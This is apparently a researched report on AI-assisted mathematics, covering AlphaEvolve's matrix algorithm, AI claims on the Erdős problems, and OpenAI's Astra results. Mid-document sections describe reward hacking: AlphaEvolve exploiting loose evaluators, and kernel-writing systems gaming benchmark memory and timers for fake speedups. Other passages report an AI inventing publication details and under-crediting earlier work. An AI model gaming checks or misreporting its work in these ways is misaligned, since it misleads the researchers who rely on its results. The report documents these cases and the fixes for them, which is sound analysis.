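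The trick requires the entries to commute, that is, *xy* = *yx*. Multiplying out the brackets gives *a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₁*b*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + *b*₂*b*₁. The third term is *b*₂*a*₂, but the correct answer contains *a*₂*b*₂. The two are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for matrices. For example, if *X* is a 2×2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and *Y* has its only 1 in the bottom left, then *XY* has its 1 in the top left and *YX* has it in the bottom right.

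This matters because the main use of a small algorithm is to multiply large matrices. One divides each large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, applies the algorithm to the blocks as if they were numbers, and repeats the process for each product of blocks. Winograd's formula would give wrong answers at the first step. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's algorithms work on blocks because they always keep the part from *A* on the left and the part from *B* on the right in each product.

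Each time the matrix width *n* quadruples, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 48 or 49, so it is proportional to *n* raised to the power log₄ 48 or log₄ 49.

| Method | Multiplications for 4×4 | Works on blocks | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplication | 64 | Yes | 3 |
| Strassen (1969), applied twice | 49 | Yes | 2.807 |
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | No | – |
| Waksman (1970), Rosowski (2019) | 46 | No | – |
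| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Yes | 2.792 |

For matrices 4,096 entries wide, six levels of blocks take 48⁶ (12.2 billion) multiplications, 12% fewer than 49⁶ (13.8 billion). The commuting methods could help only at the last level, where the blocks are single numbers, so they cannot improve the exponent.

The critics were right that known methods could multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 48 multiplications. But AlphaEvolve found the kind of method that matters for large matrices, and the forum poster calls most of the DeepMind paper careful on this point, objecting mainly to a sentence about algorithms of "rank" less than 49. Specialists would know that "rank" excludes methods that rely on commutativity, but other readers could easily miss this.

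Priority within the narrower category is also in question. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, credit AlphaEvolve with the discovery but note in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result earlier.

### What one multiplication is worth

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that the result had much practical value or theoretical interest. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), he noted that the algorithm uses complex numbers even when both matrices are real. Since multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, the algorithm would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices.

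Dumas and his co-authors removed the need for complex numbers within weeks. They changed the coordinates of AlphaEvolve's algorithm, using the fact that (*UAV*⁻¹)(*VBW*⁻¹) = *U*(*AB*)*W*⁻¹ for any invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W*. With the right choice of these three, all the complex numbers disappear and the algorithm still uses 48 products. The new version is more useful because it works for any kind of number that allows division by 2, but it took human experts to see that the complex numbers were unnecessary.

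Additions are a bigger obstacle. The forum post counted 1,264 in AlphaEvolve's algorithm and 318 in the 49-multiplication version of Strassen's, before any attempt to reduce either number. An algorithm with a lower exponent but more additions needs fewer operations only on large enough matrices. The best version from the 2025 paper by Dumas and his co-authors takes about 7*n*^2.7925 operations in total, and the corresponding version of Strassen's takes 5*n*^2.8074. The first total is lower only when *n* exceeds about 7 billion, and a matrix that size is far too large for any computer to store.

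By October 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) had reduced the 7 to 5.67. Counting only the leading terms, this lowers the break-even point to about 4,500, a realistic size. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) offers a variant with smaller rounding errors. But operation counts do not translate directly into running time. According to the forum post, Maple mostly relies on ordinary multiplication because good memory use usually makes it the fastest choice.

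### The matrix records in 2026

The record of 48 products for complex matrices still stands. Epoch AI lists finding a 47-product algorithm as an unsolved problem, and the October 2026 paper also starts from 48. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found a 47-product algorithm, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Epoch AI rates the problem "moderately interesting" and warns that someone might solve it with more computing power without learning any mathematics.

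AlphaEvolve's 4×4 algorithm was never close to the record for the matrix multiplication exponent, which is a separate record. Theorists already had a bound of about 2.3713 in 2025, though Davis calls the algorithms behind it completely impractical. AlphaEvolve later contributed to that record. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Its method turns the search for a bound into an optimization problem in which any solution that meets the constraints proves a bound, so a program can check the result here too. The team's own optimizer achieved about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to the optimizer added the other 40%.

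That record lasted about two months. OpenAI's AI then reduced the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, and Shpilka (2026) explained the result in late October in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24, OpenAI released a preprint claiming that the exponent is exactly 9/4. If the proof holds, the old conjecture that the exponent is 2 is false. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the preprint came with a machine-checked proof of only part of the argument. Whether or not the proof holds, 9/4 is far below the 48-product algorithm's exponent of 2.792, so that algorithm remains of interest only for its possible practical use and for the question of how few products are needed to multiply 4×4 matrices.

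### Results on other mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Davis complained that the team had published only the 13 problems with improvements, which made the success rate hard to interpret. He asked, for example, whether they had tried the kissing problem only in 11 dimensions. The problem is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. The proven upper limit is 868, so this closed about 0.4% of the gap.

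The November 2025 paper by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner answers much of this complaint. It covers 67 problems and includes the failures and the problems the team tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others.

Some of the improvements are small. One concerns Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The space here is finite, and its coordinates are remainders after division by a prime *p*. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with at most ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛ points for roughly half of the primes. The earlier bound had the same first two terms plus an unspecified multiple of *p*. For *p* = 101, the new bound is 266,501 points, and the improvement affects only a term on the order of 101. Two other Google systems then produced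 a proof and a version of it checked in Lean, so the result is correct.

The four-dimensional Kakeya construction shows why novelty is harder to judge. Georgiev and colleagues found that it was identical to a published construction except in a three-dimensional part of the space. They had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper containing that construction, but the paper could have been in the language model's training data.

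They consider AlphaEvolve excellent at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. A record of this kind may be correct and new but soon surpassed. They note that further work had already improved some of the results announced in May, and *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or surpasses AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

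The results also depend on the user. In one test on a problem related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions as soon as the team told it what size was possible. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, describes many months of effort to discover hidden constraints and find scores that led to valid solutions. The estimate of a few hours probably covers only the initial setup.

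### Exploiting a loose evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some gaps arose because a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluator tested it only at selected points.

Suppose an evaluator tests a function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20π*x*) equals 1 at every one of these points, so it passes, but halfway between them it equals −1. Testing more points doesn't fix this, because the search can then find a faster wave that equals 1 at all of them.

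A better repair is to require a safety margin. If the function's slope is never steeper than *L*, its value can fall by at most 0.05*L* between a tested point and the midpoint to the next. An evaluator that requires a value of at least 0.05*L* at every tested point therefore cannot accept a function that goes negative. The cosine has a maximum slope of about 63, so it would need a value of at least 3.1 at each tested point, and it fails because its value there is only 1. This rule also rejects some valid functions, but for a claimed discovery that is safer than accepting an invalid one.

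An evaluator can also be correct and still guide the search badly. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, counting the touching pairs gives no credit for pairs that almost touch. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on the distances between cylinders. Such a score is safe for guiding the search as long as the final result is checked with an exact test, because the problem requires the cylinders to actually touch.

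### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, released the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025 to speed up machine learning. The system writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. There was no exact final test for these kernels. The scoring code compared each kernel's output with a reference program's and measured how much faster the kernel ran. Flaws in this scoring produced some of the reported speedups.

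*Kevin* (2025), a paper on another kernel-writing system, describes one such flaw in KernelBench, the benchmark on which Sakana's kernels were scored. The benchmark ran the reference program first, and the kernel under test could then receive the same memory for its own output, with the correct answers still in it, so a kernel that computed only part of the output would pass. A kernel that computed only 1% of a million numbers could appear nearly 100 times as fast as one that computed them all. The fix was to run the tested kernel first, before any correct answers were in memory.

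The timer also had a flaw. The system in *CUDA-L1* (2025) learned to create extra streams (separate queues of work on the chip), which distorted the timing. The benchmark reported an 18-fold speedup although the computation was no faster.

Sakana AI published a fuller correction in September 2025. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that existing benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and too little variety in their tests. They introduce a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, and a step that screens out incorrect kernels, and they still report kernels that beat the standard PyTorch versions under the new rules. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) summarizes the cheating that the company's researchers documented, which produced fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some kernels returned fixed outputs for particular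 inputs, and others relied on assumptions about a model's weights.

Even with the memory and timing flaws fixed, such a test is weaker than the check on a matrix algorithm. The 4,096 equations cover every possible pair of matrices, but a benchmark runs a kernel on a limited number of inputs, and the kernel may fail on others. *Kernel Contracts* proposes testing on input sizes that the generator has not seen, but acknowledges that this will not eliminate the problem.

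*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still used Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels for a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and reviewed it for gaming. If it failed, they reviewed the next fastest, and continued until one passed or they ran out of candidates.

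## The Erdős problems: correct answers to questions already answered or misstated

Unlike the tests on Sakana's kernels, a proof covers every case its theorem describes, but it can still answer a question that was settled decades ago or a misstated version of the intended question. Both happened repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, when AI companies tried their systems on the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed well over a thousand problems, which vary widely in difficulty.

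Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started listing the Erdős problems in early 2023 because he kept losing track of which ones had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine, he put the list on a website for his own convenience and thought perhaps nobody else would use it. By the end of October 2025 it had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open", which meant only that Bloom knew of no published solution.

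### The October 2025 announcement

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician, had been trying out ChatGPT for literature searches. He told Scientific American that he entered one of the open problems and it cited a paper that solved it. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then ran thousands of queries and found published solutions to nine more.

An OpenAI researcher posted that the two had "found solutions" to ten problems listed as open. An earlier post in the thread had made clear that this was a literature search, but "found" can also mean "worked out", and OpenAI staff soon said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found papers that he personally had not known about. The staff withdrew their posts.

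Sawhney and Sellke describe the work accurately in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They list ten problems with previously published solutions and ten more with noteworthy partial progress in the literature. They explain that this work is worth doing because Erdős scattered his problems over many disorganized sources, and mathematicians have wasted effort on questions that others had already settled.

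Keyword searches miss such solutions because the people who wrote them often did not know they were answering one of Erdős's questions. The answer to Problem 1089 is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. A language model can recognize the same mathematics in different words, and checking its answer only requires reading the paper it names. Bloom himself said GPT-5 had been very useful for finding such papers. According to Scientific American, AI tools later helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding existing literature.

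### Problem 124 and its missing condition

At the end of November 2025, the startup Harmonic announced a real proof from Aristotle, its system for writing proofs in Lean. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician working with the company, had given Aristotle Problem 124, and it returned a complete proof within hours. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote, "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute," as quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

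The problem starts with several whole numbers *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question on the website was whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, using each power of each number at most once. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, 20 = 16 + 3 + 1.

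The answer follows from applying a known result, Brown's criterion, to the list of all the powers in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. If the list starts with 1 and no later term exceeds the sum of the terms before it by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list.

To check this, let *N* be any term after the initial 1s. For each chosen number *d*, let *d*^*m* be its smallest power that is at least *N*. The smaller powers of *d* add up to (*d*^*m* − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*N* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, the sums for all the chosen numbers total at least *N* − 1. So the criterion holds at every step, and this short argument solves the problem.

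Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper. Their version excludes every power below an exponent chosen in advance, including *d*⁰ = 1. It also requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor, since without any 1s a set of even numbers could produce only even sums. Excluding the 1s lowers each number's total by 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the guaranteed total drops from *N* − 1 to *N* − 4, which is too small for Brown's criterion, so the short proof fails for the intended question.

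Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left out the condition in two of them. The website copied the version without the condition, and nobody seems to have noticed that this version was easy until Aristotle solved it.

Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm the statement. He was right to raise this, but comparing the Lean code with the website would not have caught the error. Alexeev believed that his formal statement matched the page, and the page matched two of Erdős's papers. Erdős himself had made the mistake, whereas the one in the Fermat example given earlier came from translating the theorem into Lean.

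### Seven hundred problems, thirteen answers

Most announcements of this kind covered only successes. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of what happened when a Google DeepMind team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems marked open in early December 2025.

| Stage | Number | Share of 700 | Share of the 200 graded |
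|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% | – |
| Answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 | 30% | – |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 | 29% | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% | 31.5% |
| Correct for the question as meant | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Not found in earlier literature | 4 | 0.6% | 2% |

The other 12 answers that passed were ambiguous, for example because the question itself was open-ended.

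The verifier in the second row is a language model, not a proof checker. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, as a loop in which a generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser tries to fix them. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the loop repeats until the system accepts a conclusion as reliable.

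Feng and colleagues considered using Lean instead. However, Lean's libraries contain only a tiny part of the research literature, which limits the results a proof can build on, and an expert would still have had to check each formal statement.

The verifier accepted many flawed answers. Excluding ambiguous answers, 625 problems had no technically correct answer from Aletheia that passed the verifier. For 137 of these (22%), the verifier accepted a flawed answer. The revision loop probably contributed, because each revision can remove the errors the verifier detects and leave those it misses. Nobody graded the other 488 problems, for which the verifier accepted no answer, so the number of correct solutions it rejected is unknown.

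Even so, the screening was useful because few people can judge such proofs and the team could not have read answers to all 700 problems. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, cut the 212 answers to 27, which specialists then examined.

Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to Problem 1051 and could not agree on whether it was correct, even after a debate. One marked it wrong because a key step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without proving anything, while the other four thought the step was standard enough. The paper therefore uses a solution from a later run.

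### Correct answers to the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. This was partly because the team had not given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, and mathematicians use some terms, such as "complete", in more than one sense. A better prompt might have raised the 6.5%. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out of the problem statement.

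Problem 654 shows how much one condition can matter. The question is whether, given *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample by putting half of the points on the vertical axis, at heights 3^*k* and −3^*k*, and the other half on the horizontal axis, at 2^*j* and −2^*j*.

A point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2^*j* and −2^*j*, so the *n*/2 points on the other axis give it only *n*/4 different distances. The points on its own axis add fewer than *n*/2, for a total below 3*n*/4. The same holds for points on the horizontal axis. A circle crosses each axis at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would have to pass through two on each axis. By a standard theorem about chords, the product of the two heights would then equal the product of the two horizontal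 positions, so a power of 3 would equal a power of 2, which is impossible.

The counterexample is correct for the problem as stated on the website. But in two earlier papers Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, and this construction puts all its points on two lines. Aletheia also tried the version with that requirement and got it wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore count the result as a partial solution.

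Problem 75 was harder to diagnose. The problem is to find an infinite graph that needs ℵ₁ colors (the smallest uncountable number) if connected points must differ in color, and whose finite parts all contain large sets of unconnected points. Aletheia solved it by citing a 2020 theorem. Another internal model solved a stronger version that Erdős had also proposed, with a proof that the team had to repair. Outside experts then pointed out that the graph was also supposed to have only ℵ₁ points. Erdős had included this condition in two papers but omitted it from the one the website followed. The second model's graph has 2^ℵ₁ points, which is more than ℵ₁, so it does not answer the intended question, and Problem 75 is not among the 13.

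### Nine answers that were already known

Nine of the 13 remaining answers were already in the literature. For five of them, Aletheia reported that someone had solved the problem, although in one case it invented publication details for a paper that is still unpublished. For the other four, it produced a proof, and people later found an earlier solution.

Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs for those four and saw no direct copying. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed the arguments during training, which Lean can't detect either. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

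Several groups at first thought they had a new solution to one of the four, Problem 397. Aletheia found a simple counterexample in December, and its team held it back while checking the literature. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle then found the same counterexample, and their users announced it in January. The problem later turned out to be a variant of one from the 2012 test that China used to choose its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

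The number of apparently new solutions peaked at nine. It fell as the team searched further, again when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after publication. Every reduction came from problems with the literature, not from mathematical errors. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose senior authors include Terence Tao, still gives the count as five, presumably from an earlier version of the team's paper.

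According to the team's experts, none of the remaining four solutions would make a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of student exercises. The solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from published theorems, and Aletheia misquoted the theorem it used. The best result is for Problem 1051, which asks when a certain infinite sum is irrational. Aletheia and several mathematicians later generalized it in a paper. Feng and colleagues conclude that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They found that deciding whether a solution was new took longer than deciding whether it was correct.

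### How often "solved" became "already known"

Tao and other mathematicians kept a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Jiang and colleagues summarize its final version, which runs to June 30, 2026. The record lists 57 problems on which AI worked without significant human help and nobody has found comparable earlier work. Another 24 initially met the same description, but someone later found comparable work in the literature. So about 30% of these 81 apparent discoveries had a precedent.

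The true share is probably higher, because people have had less time to find precedents for recent entries. Few of those entries were searched as thoroughly as Aletheia's answers, where five of the nine apparently new ones were ruled out. Some of the 57 are partial, incorrect or unverified results rather than solutions.

In January 2026, Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Someone then found an earlier solution. Feng and colleagues still list the result as novel, presumably because the proof is different.

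Problem 728, about divisibility among factorials, has held up better. Tao called the solution a milestone because AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, in the spirit of the question, with no earlier solution that anyone could find. The wording of this problem was also unclear, and the website's users had to reconstruct what Erdős meant. The acknowledgments in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) credit one participant with producing the original proofs using AI, another with searching the literature, and Tao with finding further related papers. The argument closely follows earlier work by Carl Pomerance, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the problem open but minor.

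The public record does not count failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. A separate database of attempts, described by The Decoder, put the rate at 1–2% in early 2026. That is close to Aletheia's 13 in 700, though the latter includes the answers that only pointed to published solutions.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Leading mathematicians accepted the result as new and important.

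In an ordinary square grid, most points have four neighbors at distance 1. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each interior point also has 16 others at a distance of √65 steps, counting all signs and orders. Shrinking the grid until √65 steps equal one unit gives most points 16 neighbors at distance 1. Some larger numbers can be written as sums of two squares in more ways, but they need larger grids. The number of neighbors therefore grows with *n*, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, even *n*^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

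The model found arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+*δ*) pairs at unit distance, for some fixed *δ* > 0 and arbitrarily large *n*. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version of the proof that they checked themselves. Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The new construction replaces these with number systems of increasing degree. These form grids in a space with *f* complex dimensions, and keeping only one coordinate of each point gives a set of points in the plane.

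The construction has at most *A*^*f* points, and the number of unit-distance pairs per point is at least about *B*^*f*, where *A* and *B* are constants greater than 1. Since *B*^*f* = (*A*^*f*)^(log *B*/log *A*), the number of pairs per point grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of points, which the conjecture had ruled out. The difficult part is keeping *A* and *B* constant as *f* increases, and the proof relies on known theorems by Golod and Shafarevich about infinite families of number systems to do this.

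The advantage over Erdős's grid was at first extremely small, with *δ* about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who had checked the proof, soon raised *δ* to about 0.014. The best proven upper limit still corresponds to a *δ* of 1/3.

### Why mathematicians accepted it

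The question was unlikely to have been misstated. Bloom's site lists 14 references to it in Erdős's writings, and Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof. An overlooked solution was also unlikely. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to build a counterexample. On April 16, Bloom had included it in a list of ten leading Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression from earlier AI results that all Erdős problems were trivial.

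Specialists also checked the proof in detail. Sawhney and Sellke, who had run the October literature search, asked the number theorist Daniel Litt, who soon convinced himself that it was correct, to review it. Timothy Gowers wrote that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals.

Formal checking supplemented this review. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes only two earlier published results. The researchers compared both with their sources by hand.

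The *Remarks*, written by nine mathematicians, gives differing views on how much the result teaches. Bloom gives a "moderated yes" on whether it improves understanding of geometry, because it shows that number theory has more to offer there than people had suspected but introduces no powerful new geometric tools. He suggests that people missed the construction because most were trying to prove the conjecture, and few who worked on it knew the necessary number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof, but she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble them. This seems a fair account of what the model contributed, and the result is still new.

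Wood also objected that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) lists credit among the norms that the result challenges. Similar disputes followed over larger theorems later in the year. These earlier works supplied ingredients but, unlike the precedents for Aletheia's answers, did not contain the solution.

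In June, Spektrum der Wissenschaft's *KI inspiriert Mathematiker* reported that mathematicians had disproved another Erdős conjecture, more than 50 years old, after taking inspiration from an AI's solution.

### The count in late 2026

| Date | Problems on Bloom's site | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 38% |
| Early 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 41% |
| September 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 46% |

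The September figures come from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Many of the 145 additional solved problems had solutions that were found in existing literature, and Bloom may have added some problems that were already solved. The figures predate OpenAI's large release of mathematical results in October.

The announcement introduced a benchmark that avoids several weaknesses of the earlier claims. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty, and Epoch AI says that each had to be a problem whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system gets the same problems and the same budget of $300 per problem, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so failures are visible. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems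 solved none. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

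## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases: proof checking, withdrawals and credit

Less than a year after its staff withdrew the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, OpenAI began releasing proofs in batches. It announced ten results on August 1, 2026, and in October released 722 manuscripts and a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between elementary particles. Reviewers have so far found few errors that OpenAI could not repair. Most disputes were about credit for earlier work or about whether Lean had checked the theorem OpenAI announced.

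### The ten results of August 2026

An internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model at the time, found the ten proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total token cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. Staff then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and it wrote a Lean proof of each result. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve, so its success rate cannot be calculated from the ten results.

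One result disproves Alain Connes's 1980 conjecture that, for one rigid class of groups, a related algebraic object identifies each group uniquely. Astra found infinitely many different groups that share the same object, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Another result answers Erdős Problem 183, about networks in which every two points are linked and each link has a color. Six points are enough to guarantee a triangle of a single color when there are two colors, and 17 are enough when there are three. Astra proved that the minimum number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of colors increases.

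The two results that caused the most trouble concern sphere packing and sofic groups.

### Packing balls in many dimensions

The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill space without overlapping. In three dimensions, the best packing fills about 74% of the space. In high dimensions, the known lower and upper limits are far apart. Some packing in *n* dimensions fills at least about 2^(−*n*) of the space, and a bound from 1978 shows that none can fill more than about 2^(−0.599*n*). In 1,000 dimensions, the upper limit is more than 10¹²⁰ times the lower one, and changing 0.599 only to 0.609 would reduce the upper limit by a factor of about 1,000.

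The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that Astra's bound is the first improvement to the general upper limit since 1978. OpenAI says the new bounds reach the "Cohn–Elkies threshold". The name refers to a method Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Their method turns the search for an upper limit into a search for a suitable function *f*.

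Take balls of diameter 1, so that their centers are at least 1 apart, and suppose the centers form a regular lattice with one center per volume *V*. Choose *f* so that it is never positive at distances of 1 or more, and so that its Fourier transform *f̂*, which breaks *f* down into waves, is never negative. A standard identity, the Poisson summation formula, then relates two sums:

Σ *f*(*x*) = (1/*V*) Σ *f̂*(*t*)

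The left side sums *f* over the lattice points *x*. Every term except *f*(0) is zero or negative, so the total is at most *f*(0). The right side sums *f̂* over a matching lattice of frequencies *t*, and no term is negative, so the total is at least *f̂*(0)/*V*. The number of balls per unit of volume, 1/*V*, therefore cannot exceed *f*(0)/*f̂*(0). Cohn and Elkies showed that the same limit applies to irregular packings. The threshold in OpenAI's announcement is presumably the best limit that any *f* can give.

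### A group that permutations cannot imitate

A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube or the integers under addition. A group is *sofic* if permutations of finite sets can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy.

In a ring of 1,000 seats, each whole number *k* from −10 to 10 can stand for moving everyone *k* seats clockwise. Moving by 3 and then by 4 has the same effect as moving by 7, and two different numbers never send a person from the same starting seat to the same destination. The ring therefore imitates this part of addition perfectly. Soficity requires less, because it allows both properties to fail for a small fraction of the seats, as long as that fraction can be made as small as desired.

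Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years nobody found an exception. Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó proved that sofic groups satisfy two well-known conjectures, one by Kaplansky and one by Lück, so both would hold for all groups if every group were sofic. A non-sofic group rules out this route to a general proof but does not refute either conjecture.

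Astra's proof relies on two earlier theorems, which the Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest describes. Gábor Kun, who works there, proved the first, about finite networks that approximate groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity. After a negligible change, such a network splits into *expanders*, pieces so well connected that removing only a few links cannot cut off a large part. Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology then showed that if a good approximation consists of a single expander, any group commuting with the rigid one must itself be close to finite groups in a strong sense.

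Kun's theorem gives many expanders, while the theorem by Kun and Thom needs a single one. Astra found a way to match the separate pieces and extract one good approximation from them. It then chose a commuting group, a copy of Thompson's group *V*, that lacks the required closeness to finite groups. The combined group is therefore not sofic, because assuming that it is leads to a contradiction.

### The charge of misconduct

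Within days, mathematicians objected to how OpenAI presented both results. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the sphere-packing proof hinges on an argument from a 2016 paper by Cohn and Stephen Miller, but OpenAI's manuscript presented the argument as its own. Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, accused the company of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others". He said the pattern looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct.

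Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, had a narrower complaint about the non-sofic group. OpenAI wrote in its original press release that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but Kun's theorem dates from 2016 and the one by Kun and Thom from 2019. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these papers in the manuscript, and he blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the rest. The Rényi Institute, which employs Kun and so has an interest in the matter, confirms that the manuscript names both theorems as its main inputs.

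OpenAI changed the sentence, and a later version of the release simply calls the problems long-standing. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company also planned small updates to the paper.

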